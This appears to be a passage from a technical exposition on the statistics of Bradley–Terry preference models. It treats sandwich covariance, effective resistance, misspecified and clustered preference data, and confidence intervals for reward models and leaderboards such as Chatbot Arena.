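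Some other methods have the same asymptotic efficiency as maximum likelihood. A spectral estimator scores each item by the share of time a random walk spends there. The walk moves from one item to another more often when the second beats the first more often. Fang and colleagues describe a two-step version that matches the asymptotic efficiency of maximum likelihood by estimating suitable weights from the data. In small samples, a biased estimator, such as one that shrinks rewards towards zero, can have a smaller mean squared error than maximum likelihood or the two-step estimator.

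### Hessian, Fisher information and observed gradients

Because the information equality makes several matrices coincide, authors and software often use their names interchangeably. Let $p$ be the true probability that a judge prefers the first response, and let $\sigma$ be the model's prediction. For a linear reward, the weight that one comparison puts on $gg^\top$ is:

| Matrix | Source of the labels | Weight on $gg^\top$ | Weight if $\sigma=0.9$ and $p=0.7$ |
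|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Hessian | Judges | $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ | 0.09 |
| Fisher information | Model | $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ | 0.09 |
| Average outer product of gradients | Judges | $p(1-p)+(p-\sigma)^2$ | 0.25 |

The top two rows agree even when the model is wrong because, with a linear reward, the Hessian does not depend on the labels. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) gives the general rule for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes this one: the model determines the Hessian, while the true distribution determines the gradient covariance. In a neural network, the term with $\nabla^2u$ can also make the expected Hessian differ from the Fisher information.

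The average outer product, which machine-learning papers often call the "empirical Fisher", need not approach the Fisher information as data accumulate, despite the name. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) points out that the gap between the two depends on how close the model is to the true distribution. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, stresses that the Fisher information averages over labels from the model. For preferences, this average can be computed without simulation because there are only two possible labels, and it equals $\sigma(1-\sigma)$.

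*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) rejects the name altogether and gives a counterexample. Fitting a mean by least squares is maximum likelihood estimation for a normal distribution with variance 1, so the Hessian and the Fisher information are both 1. If the data have variance 4, the average squared gradient converges to 4 rather than 1 as the number of observations grows. The sandwich then gives $4/n$, the correct variance of the sample mean, while the inverse Hessian gives $1/n$.

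In *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion classification from brain recordings, the average outer product needed about 500 samples to come close to the Fisher information. The Fisher information could still be a poor substitute for the expected Hessian, a mismatch the study attributes to noise and a wrong model.

Memorisation distorts these matrices in another way. If a network predicts every label in its training data with 99% confidence, the Hessian weight on each comparison is 0.0099 and the squared error is 0.0001, so the sandwich computed from the training data is 99 times smaller than the inverse Hessian. Neither measures the noise in the labels, because the network has fitted that noise.

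### Losses that break the equality

Even with a perfectly correct preference model, $V=H$ can fail if the developer minimises something other than the negative log-likelihood. One common change is to multiply each comparison's loss by a weight $w$, for example to emphasise a rare topic. The gradient is then $w$ times as large, and so is the Hessian, but $V$ contains the gradient twice:

$$H = \mathbb E\big[w\,\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top\big],\qquad V=\mathbb E\big[w^2\,\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top\big].$$

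Another option is to fit the predicted probabilities by least squares, with the loss $(t-\sigma(u))^2$. Its gradient is $2(\sigma(u)-t)\,\sigma'(u)\,g$. Differentiating again and dropping the terms that average to zero under a correct model gives

$$H = 2\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(u)^2gg^\top\big],\qquad V=4\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(u)^3gg^\top\big].$$

Both losses still recover the true parameters as data accumulate. Their errors are larger, however, and the inverse Hessian no longer measures those errors.

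As an example, let $\theta$ be the reward that judges attach to each correct citation in a response, with a true value of 1. A developer labels 1,000 comparisons. In half of them, the first response has one more correct citation than the second and wins 73% of the time. In the other half, it has three more and wins 95% of the time.

| Loss | $H$ | $V$ | Standard error of $\hat\theta$ (sandwich) | Standard error from the inverse Hessian |
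|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Preference loss, closer comparisons weighted threefold | 0.498 | 1.088 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.072 | 0.132 |

The sandwich covariance is correct in every row. With the weights, the inverse Hessian understates the variance, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 82% of the time. With squared error, the inverse Hessian greatly overstates the variance.

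The fourth column also shows how much precision each loss gives up. With squared error, the 1,000 labels determine $\theta$ only as well as 640 would under the ordinary preference loss. This is because the comparisons with a three-citation gap carry two thirds of the information about $\theta$, but the factor $\sigma'(u)$ in the gradient cuts their weight, relative to the closer comparisons, to less than a quarter of what it is under the preference loss. With the threefold weights, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 760. If the model is correct, unequal weights can only reduce precision, so the only reason to use them is doubt about the model.

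The equality does hold when a weight counts labels. If three independent judges label the same comparison, their losses are three separate terms with separate errors, so the comparison contributes three times as much to both $V$ and $H$ as it would with one label.

### Matching the number of wins

In paired-comparison models, whether the equality holds can depend on the *link function*, the curve $F$ that converts a score difference into a probability. Wang, Pan and Yan (2025), in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects*, estimate one score per item by matching each item's expected number of wins to its observed number, instead of maximising a likelihood. The resulting equations are simpler than the likelihood equations for most links, and they fit the custom of ranking teams by wins.

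Here the derivative of the expected wins takes the place of $H$ and weights each comparison by $F'(u)$. The covariance of the observed wins takes the place of $V$, with weight $F(u)(1-F(u))$. The two weights are identical for the logistic link, where matching wins is the same as maximum likelihood, but they differ for the normal curve of the Thurstone model. In that model, $F'(u)$ is 0.40 and $F(u)(1-F(u))$ is 0.25 when the items are equal, so using the inverse of the first matrix as the covariance would overstate the standard errors by 26%.

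Wang and colleagues used the full formula, with both matrices, in simulations of the Thurstone model. With 100 or 200 items and roughly 40% or more of the pairs compared, their 95% intervals contained the true score difference in 94.3% to 95.2% of repetitions. With 100 items and only 21% of pairs compared, coverage was slightly low, at 93.3% to 94.0%.

The mismatch comes from the fitting method. Maximum likelihood satisfies the information equality for the Thurstone link too, and *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) gives the resulting weight, $F'(u)^2/[F(u)(1-F(u))]$. Fitting by matching wins loses little precision. If half of an item's opponents are equal to it and half are two units weaker, the item's own contribution to the variance is only about 2% larger than under maximum likelihood.

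### Item scores as a network of resistors

When the parameters are one score per item, the inverse Hessian has a physical interpretation. For a comparison of items $i$ and $j$, $g$ has a 1 in position $i$ and a −1 in position $j$. The matrix $gg^\top$ therefore has 1 in two diagonal positions and −1 in the two positions that link $i$ with $j$. Suppose judges compare the pair $m_{ij}$ times. Adding up all the comparisons gives

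$$(nH)_{ij} = -m_{ij}\,\sigma'(u_i-u_j)\ \text{ for } i\neq j,\qquad (nH)_{ii}=\sum_{j\ne i}m_{ij}\,\sigma'(u_i-u_j),$$

where $u_i$ is the score of item $i$. A matrix of this form is a *weighted graph Laplacian*. The graph has a node for each item and an edge for each pair that judges have compared. Every row sums to zero, because adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing.

The same matrix describes a network of resistors. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, explain the correspondence through Ohm's law. Each edge becomes a resistor with conductance (the reciprocal of resistance) $m_{ij}\,\sigma'(u_i-u_j)$. When one unit of current enters at item $i$ and leaves at item $j$, the voltage difference between them is the *effective resistance*, which equals the large-sample variance of the estimated score difference $\hat u_i-\hat u_j$.

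The rules for combining resistors then also apply to combining evidence. When a developer estimates A−C as (A−B) plus (B−C), the variances add like resistances in series. If the developer instead pools independent estimates of the same difference, their precisions add like conductances in parallel.

Suppose a developer has three equally good items and 200 comparisons to spend. Each label then has $\sigma'=1/4$, so a pair with $m$ comparisons acts like a resistor with resistance $4/m$. If the developer compares A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, each resistance is 0.04. The two resistors are in series between A and C, so the estimated difference between A and C has a variance of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.28.

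In a balanced triangle, each pair receives about 67 comparisons, and each edge has a resistance of 0.06. Current from A to C can take the direct edge or the route through B, which has a resistance of 0.12. The two routes in parallel have a resistance of 0.04, so the standard error of the estimated difference between A and C is √0.04 = 0.20.

| Use of the 200 comparisons | Standard error of A−B | Standard error of B−C | Standard error of A−C |
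|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A–B–C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Balanced triangle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All on A against C | undefined | undefined | 0.14 |

The triangle estimates A−B as precisely as the chain does, with only two thirds as many direct comparisons of A and B, because the comparisons of each with C also provide information about A−B. Adding a resistor never increases the effective resistance between any two nodes, so under a correct model an extra comparison never increases the large-sample variance of an estimated score difference.

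If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the scores, the delta-method variance of the difference between scores $i$ and $j$ is $\Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{jj}-2\Sigma_{ij}$. *Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018) estimates $\Sigma$ from the Hessian and uses this variance to select pairs to label. In the balanced triangle, with scores that sum to zero, leaving out the covariance term would give a standard error of 0.16 instead of 0.20.

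In a large, well-connected graph, the variance of an estimated score difference depends mostly on how many comparisons each of the two items has. For a graph with at most one comparison per pair, Han, Luo and Xu prove that the effective resistance with unit conductances is close to $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of opponents of item $i$. For evenly matched items, the variance is four times this sum. A similar calculation works for repeated comparisons if they are spread evenly. Fang and colleagues list a Chatbot Arena dataset with 136,000 comparisons among 53 language models, an average of about 5,100 per model. If the models were evenly matched and the votes evenly spread, the standard error of a score difference would be about 0.04, or 7 points on the Elo scale.

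Data for training reward models, by contrast, usually include each response in only one comparison. Fang and colleagues report 160,000 comparisons and 320,000 responses for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. The graph therefore consists of separate pairs, and no current can flow between them. Only the shared parameters of a reward model connect the pairs, and they can make the Hessian invertible.

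### When the number of items grows

The standard argument for normality assumes a fixed number of parameters. If each new observation can add parameters, maximum likelihood estimates may converge to the wrong value. In an example by Neyman and Scott, a scientist uses the same instrument to measure many objects twice each. Each object has its own unknown mean, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the instrument's variance converges to half the true value. Measuring more objects does not help, because each mean is still estimated from only two measurements.

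Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, contrast this failure with the Bradley–Terry model, where the scores are consistent and asymptotically normal as items are added. In their setting, every pair is compared the same fixed number of times, so a new item adds a parameter but also gives every existing item a new opponent. Under their approximation to the inverse Hessian, the variance of $\hat u_i-\hat u_j$ is $1/(nH)_{ii}+1/(nH)_{jj}$. In the resistor picture, current spreads from $i$ over so many paths that only the edges next to $i$ and $j$ offer much resistance.

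Judges rarely compare every pair on a long list. Yan, Yang and Xu (2012), in *Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, allowed some pairs to go uncompared, but according to Wang and colleagues, any two items still had to share a fixed fraction of all items as common opponents. Han, Ye and colleagues then treated random designs in which the share of compared pairs tends to zero. Their normality result requires that share to be of order $N^{-1/10}$ for $N$ items, up to logarithmic factors, which is about half of all pairs when $N=1{,}000$. In 2023 Gao and coauthors lowered the requirement to order $1/N$, again up to logarithmic factors. This leaves little room for improvement, because a random graph is usually disconnected when the share falls below $\log N/N$, which is about seven opponents per item when $N=1{,}000$.

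Han, Tang and Xu extend the theory from Bradley–Terry to a broad class of models, including ones with ties or numerical margins of victory, and to uneven designs. Each pair receives a comparison independently, with a probability between $a$ and $b$. Let $M$ be the gap between the highest and lowest true scores. For the Bradley–Terry model their condition is

$$e^{6M}\sqrt{\frac{b^{10}(\log N)^8}{N\,a^{11}}}\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } N\to\infty.$$

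Each score is then asymptotically normal, with variance

$$\rho_i = \Big[\sum_{j}\sigma'(u_i-u_j)\Big]^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over the opponents of item $i$. This is the reciprocal of the item's own diagonal entry in $nH$, so uncertainty about the opponents' scores has no effect in the limit. Any fixed set of scores is also asymptotically independent, and a developer may replace the true scores in $\rho_i$ by the estimates.

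Density and score range both affect the condition through the curvature. The lower $a$ is, the fewer comparisons constrain each score. When $M$ is large, the strongest item nearly always beats the weakest, and a comparison between them has a curvature of only about $e^{-M}$. Even if judges compare every pair, $M$ can grow no faster than $\frac1{12}\log N$. The ratio $b/a$ can also grow, but only slowly.

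The condition describes a limit and is useless as a numerical test. With balanced data and a bounded score range, it reduces to $(\log N)^8/(Na)\to0$. Even if judges compare every pair, this ratio is above 5,000 for 1,000 items and does not fall below 1 until there are about 200 billion. The approximation works with far fewer items. Han, Tang and Xu simulated models with ties or numerical outcomes, using 500 to 2,000 items and comparing each pair with a probability between a few per cent and about 30%. Their 95% intervals covered the true scores 94.8% to 95.1% of the time.

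They also applied the theory to professional tennis, using a four-outcome version of the logistic model for best-of-three matches. Novak Djokovic had an estimated score of 3.24 and Andy Murray 2.87, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.20. Since the dataset has 2,742 players, the two estimates are nearly independent, and the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{0.23^2+0.20^2}\approx0.30$. The difference is 0.36, which is too small to conclude that Djokovic was better. None of the six pairwise differences among Djokovic, Nadal, Federer and Murray was statistically significant.

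These intervals all apply to a few items chosen in advance. The largest error across a long list is much bigger. Han, Luo and Xu simulated 16,384 items with about 96 opponents each. A typical score difference then has a standard error of roughly 0.33, but the largest error over all pairs averaged 2.31. With 2,048 items and about 34 opponents each, that average was 4.08.

Their theorem covers any fixed comparison graph. It splits the error in a score difference into a normal part, whose variance is the effective resistance $R$, and a remainder. The remainder depends on the *spectral gap* $\lambda$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of $nH$, which is small when few comparisons connect one part of the graph with the rest. With a bounded score range, the normal part dominates if $\lambda^2R$ grows faster than $(\log N)^4$. This condition can hold for one pair and fail for another in the same graph.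 It is harder to meet when $R$ is small, which is when the difference is estimated most precisely.

To show that the risk is real, they work out a graph in which judges compare two items $L$ times each with every other item and make no other comparisons. If the two have scores of $\log 2$ and $-\log 2$ and the others all have zero, the error in their estimated difference is approximately

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{(N-2)L}}\,Z+\frac{3}{4L},$$

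where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With $L=100$ and 100 opponents, the standard error is 0.03 and the bias of 0.0075 hardly matters. With 10,000 opponents the standard error falls to 0.003, but the bias stays at 0.0075. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true difference only about 30% of the time. Each opponent's score rests on just 200 comparisons, and the curvature of the logistic function turns the errors in those scores into a small bias that always points the same way. Averaging over more opponents removes the noise and leaves the bias, as in the example by Neyman and Scott.

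A similar bias appears when a model combines many item scores with a few shared coefficients, as on a leaderboard that adjusts for response length. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* proves that, as the number of items grows, the limiting distribution of the scores is centred on the truth but that of the coefficients is not. If judges compare every pair of the $N$ items a fixed number of times, each score rests on about $N$ comparisons and has an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. A shared coefficient uses all of the roughly $N^2$ comparisons, so its random error is only of order $1/N$. The squared errors of the scores are also of order $1/N$, so the bias they cause in the coefficient is of the same order as its standard error. The inverse Hessian gives the right width for the coefficient's interval, but the interval needs a bias correction to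 be centred correctly.

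## When the preference model is wrong or labels are correlated

The inverse Hessian is the right covariance if the Bradley–Terry model gives the correct probability for every comparison and the labels are independent. Preference data often violate both conditions. Judges may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, and one judge usually supplies many labels. Both problems change the error bars, and a wrong model also changes the value that the fit converges to.

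### The pseudo-true parameter

When no parameter reproduces the judges' true probabilities, the estimate still converges, as labels accumulate, to the parameter $\theta^*$ that minimises the expected loss. This is called the *pseudo-true parameter*. Huber's 1967 paper and Halbert White's 1982 article *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* showed that maximum likelihood estimates are asymptotically normal around this value, with the sandwich covariance.

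Let $p$ be the true probability that a judge prefers the first response and $q=\sigma(u)$ the probability under the model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the expected preference loss is a constant plus

$$\mathbb E_{\text{design}}\left[p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between the true and the fitted label probabilities. The average runs over the *design*, the distribution from which the developer draws comparisons to label. If some parameter makes $q=p$ for every comparison, it minimises the loss under any design. Otherwise a better fit to one kind of comparison means a worse fit to another, and the best compromise depends on how often each kind occurs. Setting the gradient to zero gives

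$$\mathbb E_{\text{design}}\big[(q-p)\,g\big]=0,$$

so at the pseudo-true parameter the prediction errors cancel out on average but do not disappear.

Suppose judges choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 4 to 1 at each step would imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. By symmetry, the fitted gap $s$ between A and B equals the gap between B and C. With equal sampling of the three pairs, A's fitted wins have to match its actual wins:

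$$\sigma(s)+\sigma(2s)=0.8+0.5.$$

The solution is $s\approx0.417$, so the fitted gap between A and C is about 0.83. If the developer never samples A against C, $s=\log4$ fits the other two pairs exactly, and the gap is 2.77.

| Share of comparisons between A and C | Fitted A−C gap | Fitted P(A≻C), true value 50% | Fitted P(A≻B), true value 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.77 | 94% | 80% |
| 10% | 1.87 | 87% | 72% |
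| One third | 0.83 | 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 0.14 | 54% | 52% |

In each row, the other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally. More labels would not bring these gaps closer together, because each is the limit for an infinite number of labels. Two teams with the same judges and software could therefore converge to different rewards if they divided their comparisons differently among the pairs.

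### What wrong models recover in simulations

Pukdee and colleagues tested this convergence on 16 synthetic items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting reward unchanged. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward relative to the best-fitting one fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 to 2.8 points for the unaltered preferences. A reward can therefore have a narrow and valid interval even when its predictions are wrong by several percentage points.

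The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the process that generates preferred responses is independent of the one that generates rejected responses. The reward is then the log of the ratio of the preferred-response density to the rejected-response density. Some datasets violate this independence, for example when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

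The model can also fail because the link function is wrong. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, let the link be any symmetric curve. In exchange, their method needs a continuous covariate that affects the outcome and varies widely enough, such as the difference between two basketball teams' recent win rates. They simulated about 100 items, with one comparison per pair, and also fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which they fixed that covariate's coefficient at its true value of 1. For an item with a true score of 0.46, the average errors were:

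| Distribution of the noise | Bradley–Terry | Semiparametric |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.167 | −0.008 |
| Logistic, variance 1 | 0.206 | −0.016 |
| Skewed mixture, variance 1 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Standard logistic (Bradley–Terry correct) | 0.012 | −0.070 |

Much of the Bradley–Terry error is in the scale. Logistic noise with variance 1 has exactly the shape that the model assumes, and a fit with a free coefficient would multiply every parameter by 1.81, leaving their ratios correct. Song and colleagues also report that the coefficients of the other covariates stayed unbiased under every noise distribution, and suggest that the large number of comparisons may explain this. A simpler explanation is that, in their set-up, the direct effects of those covariates exactly cancel their indirect effects through the special covariate, so the net effect is zero at any scale. The result may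 not carry over to covariates with a nonzero net effect.

With normal noise, the semiparametric 95% intervals, which use a sandwich-type covariance, contained the true values in 93.4% to 96.7% of repetitions.

A developer can also choose a target that does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model or the design. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines scores directly as functions of the true preference probabilities. One of them is the *Borda score*, a model's average probability of beating each of the others. In the three-response example, the Borda scores of A, B and C are 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35, however often judges see each pair. Another is a Bradley–Terry score obtained by fitting the log odds of all pairs by least squares with equal weights. It gives an A−C gap of 0.92, compared with 0.83 from the preference loss under equal sampling.

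The method predicts the preference probabilities with machine learning and then uses the observed labels to correct them. In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals from the uncorrected predictions contained the true scores in only 5% to 20% of runs. With the correction, coverage was 94% to 97% for Borda scores and 85% to 90% for Bradley–Terry scores. When the Bradley–Terry model was correct, an estimator based on it was more precise than one that did not assume it. The method also requires every pair to have some chance of receiving a label. If A is never compared with C, the data contain no direct evidence about the probability that A is preferred to C, and estimating it requires a modelling assumption.

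### How the inverse Hessian goes wrong

Recall that with a linear reward, a comparison's weight is $q(1-q)$ in $H$ and $p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$ in $V$. The difference has a simple form:

$$p(1-p)+(p-q)^2-q(1-q)=(p-q)(1-2q).$$

If judges choose the response with model probability $q>1/2$ more often than the model predicts, the difference is negative and the inverse Hessian overstates the variance. If the model is overconfident, so that judges choose this response less often than predicted, the inverse Hessian understates the variance.

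| True $p$ | Fitted $q$ | Weight in $V$ | Weight in $H$ | Variance from the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.21 | Too large |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 | Too small |

The fit to a single dataset is often too cautious about some pairs and overconfident about others, because these errors must cancel in the gradient. In the three-response example with equal sampling, it is too cautious about A–B and B–C and overconfident about A–C, by about 20 percentage points for each pair. With 3,000 comparisons, the standard error of the A−C gap is 0.055 from the inverse Hessian and 0.060 from the sandwich estimator, so the two can nearly agree even when the model is badly wrong.

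The larger number also includes the randomness in which pairs the developer draws. If the developer fixes 1,000 comparisons for each pair in advance, a pair's average prediction error, $p-q$, is constant and adds no noise. The pair's weight in the true $V$ is then only $p(1-p)$, and the standard error is 0.055. The usual estimate of $V$ still includes $(p-q)^2$, which makes the sandwich standard error slightly too large.

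If the reward is not linear in its parameters, $H$ also includes the term $\mathbb E[(q-p)\,\nabla^2u]$, which can add or remove curvature when the model is wrong. Software that substitutes the Fisher information for the Hessian omits this term, so its sandwich covariance can be wrong even if its estimate of $V$ is correct.

White's 1982 article introduced a test of the model that compares $V$ and $H$. When a few pairs have many labels each, it is simpler to compare the fitted and observed shares of wins. In the example, A's observed share of wins against C differs from the prediction by about 12 standard errors. Reward-model data rarely repeat a pair, so a developer would have to group comparisons first, for instance by topic or predicted probability.

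### Labels that share a judge or a prompt

One annotator who likes long answers will tend to push the estimated reward for length in the same direction with every label. The loss gradients of that annotator's labels are then correlated, even if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the average judge. The *clustered sandwich* allows for this by adding up the gradients within each cluster $c$, here an annotator, before squaring them:

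$$V=\frac1n\sum_c\mathbb E\big[s_cs_c^\top\big],\qquad s_c=\sum_{i\in c}\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*).$$

The products inside $s_cs_c^\top$ include every covariance between two labels from the same annotator. The formula assumes only that different annotators are independent.

Suppose 40 annotators each label 10 comparisons between a long and a short response, and the gradients of any two labels by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.2. If one gradient has variance $v$, an annotator's sum has variance

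$$10v+10\times9\times0.2\,v=28v,$$

whereas independent labels would give $10v$. The variance of the estimate is therefore 2.8 times as large, and the 400 labels are worth only about 143 independent ones. In general the factor is $1+(m-1)\rho$ for $m$ labels per annotator and correlation $\rho$. If judges are on average indifferent to length, the standard error of its reward is:

| Annotators | Labels from each | Total labels | Standard error |
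|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.05 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 40 people would barely reduce the standard error. Even unlimited labels would leave it at 0.14, because they would still reflect the tastes of only 40 people.

Correlated errors do not always inflate the variance. An annotator who tends to choose whichever response comes first also makes correlated errors, but if the order is random, this habit raises the estimated reward for length as often as it lowers it. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) reviews the textbook result for linear regression, in which the inflation depends on the within-cluster correlations of both the errors and the covariates. It argues that researchers should decide whether to cluster based on how they collected the data.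 Differences between the 40 annotators are sampling error if the annotators are a sample of the users whom a developer wants to serve, but not if the developer wants to know only what these 40 people prefer.

Labels can also share a prompt. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons from one person's reading of one prompt. Treating the ranking as one cluster avoids counting it as 36 independent judgements. If annotators label several prompts and prompts have several annotators, a two-way version adds the $V$ clustered by annotator to the $V$ clustered by prompt, then subtracts the $V$ clustered by each combination of annotator and prompt to avoid double counting. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for AI judges, clusters its Bradley–Terry standard errors by pair.

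The clustered formula needs many clusters. *CoArena* (2026), which proposes a live arena for AI agents, clusters by judge and publishes intervals only when there are more judges than parameters. With $G$ judges, the estimate of $V$ comes from only $G$ vectors, so if $G is too small, some score differences would appear to have no error. In its example, five agents receive 211 votes, and every agent gets an interval if 211 people cast those votes, but none does if only three people did.

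AI judges can also be statistically dependent. *JudgeSense* (2026) studies how AI judges respond to changes in their prompts, using 25 model versions from eight vendors. It clusters by vendor and uses Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution, so a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. It also cites Kohli's finding that nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, this would imply a correlation of about 0.44. Clustering widens the interval to account for this dependence, but it does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

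### The intervals on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in April 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the models' scores as the values that minimise the expected preference loss when every pair of models is equally likely to be compared, so the scores are defined even if the Bradley–Terry model does not hold. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) uses the same kind of definition for AI systems made of several parts, such as a model and its tools.

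The site collected more votes on pairs of models with similar strength, so an ordinary fit would have converged to the scores for that uneven design. Chiang and colleagues correct this by dividing the loss of each vote by the probability of showing that pair. In the three-response example, if judges see A–C in only 10% of comparisons, the correction changes the limit of the fitted gap from 1.87 to 0.83, the value for equal sampling. The corrected estimate is less precise than one from equal sampling because each of the few A–C labels gets a large weight. With 3,000 labels, its standard error is 0.097, compared with 0.060 under equal sampling.

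Chiang and colleagues compared the sandwich with the bootstrap by replaying 213,576 real votes. The sandwich intervals were wider than the bootstrap intervals in small samples, but they were more stable and became narrower in large samples. On synthetic votes generated from known Bradley–Terry scores, both methods achieved about the intended coverage, with intervals of almost the same width. Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples.

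The synthetic votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, so this test did not cover the misspecification that the sandwich covariance is designed to handle. In the replay, the scores fitted to all the votes were treated as the true scores, and the intervals, widened to cover all models at once, always contained them. Neither test examined dependence between votes by the same person. Users cast only 2.7 votes on average, which limits the problem, but some cast 50 or more.

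Arena-Rank, the package behind LMArena's later switch to closed-form intervals, also reweights votes to treat models with fewer battles fairly. LMArena's announcement does not give the formula for the intervals, but it must be some form of sandwich to be valid, because unequal weights break the information equality. *What Wins a Vote?* still uses the bootstrap, resampling individual battles from the French arena. This treats battles as independent, as the unclustered sandwich does. Resampling whole users would preserve the correlation between one person's votes.

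Arena turns intervals into a rank spread by setting a model's best possible rank at one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The rule is cautious for any single pair. If two scores have independent errors of the same size, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors of one score, while a direct test of the difference needs only 2.8.

### Leaderboards that people keep checking

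A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing its target if someone computes it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Arena's visitors can look at the ranking at any time, and a developer may stop collecting votes as soon as its model appears to be ahead. Each additional look increases the chance of mistaking a random fluctuation for a real difference.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured the effect of repeatedly checking a ranking, for benchmarks where all models answer the same questions. They simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the rate was below 4%. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) also notes that methods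 designed for a fixed evaluation budget do not protect against repeated checks. The sandwich estimator does not either, because it corrects the width of an interval for a single check.

*Anytime-valid* methods keep the chance of ever making a false statement below a chosen level. Khosravi and Huo's method treats evidence as the capital of an imaginary gambler who keeps betting that one model will outscore another. If that model is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Anyone can therefore check the capital after every question and stop once it reaches that level. In the simulation with six equal models, this method erred in 1.6% of runs.

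Their method does not cover pairwise battles. According to Khosravi and Huo, Gu and coauthors provide anytime-valid ranks for battles by dividing the allowed error among all ordered pairs of models. Arena's text leaderboard has 427 models and therefore 181,902 such pairs, so the capital for a pair would have to grow about 3.6 million-fold instead of 20-fold. If one model wins 60% of its battles against another and the gambler always stakes the best possible fraction, a 20-fold gain takes about 150 battles and a 3.6 million-fold gain about 750. Arena averages roughly 100 votes per pair, so certifying the order of most pairs of closely matched models would require many more votes or indirect evidence from battles with other models.

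### Freedman's objection

David Freedman's 2006 article *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* questions the value of the sandwich estimator. Freedman argues that it adds little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, he argues, the sandwich may give the right variance, but the parameter being estimated is probably meaningless, except perhaps as a descriptive statistic.

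In the three-response example, with 3,000 labels spread equally over the three pairs, a typical 95% sandwich interval for the A−C gap runs from 0.72 to 0.95. If all the labels go to A–B and B–C, it runs from 2.59 to 2.95. Each interval has the correct coverage for its own pseudo-true gap, but judges who compare A and C directly choose each half the time, which corresponds to a gap of zero.

Defenders of the sandwich covariance accept that the target is only a description of the comparisons, but argue that it is a useful one. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) interprets its intervals as intervals for the scores that best summarise a judge's comparisons within the model class. Whether that summary is useful depends on what a developer wants to do with it.

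The case for ranking by pseudo-true score is fairly strong for a leaderboard. When all pairs have equal weight, the gradient condition makes each model's fitted average win rate equal its true average win rate. In the example, A's fitted chances are 60% against B and 70% against C, and its true chances are 80% and 50%. Both pairs average 65%. A higher score always means a higher fitted average, so sorting by pseudo-true score gives the same order as sorting by true average win rate, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Arena's reweighting gives its ranking this meaning. However, the gaps between scores still don't reliably predict individual match-ups, and adding a new model can reverse the order of two existing models because it changes every average.

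The defence is weaker for a reward model, because developers use the model to change which responses the policy produces. The comparisons that matter after training may be rare or absent in the labelled data. With only A–B and B–C labels and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for the fitted reward multiplies the reference odds of A over C by 16, even though judges are indifferent between them. The sandwich interval for the A–C reward gap would still be correct, but it would not reveal the mistake.

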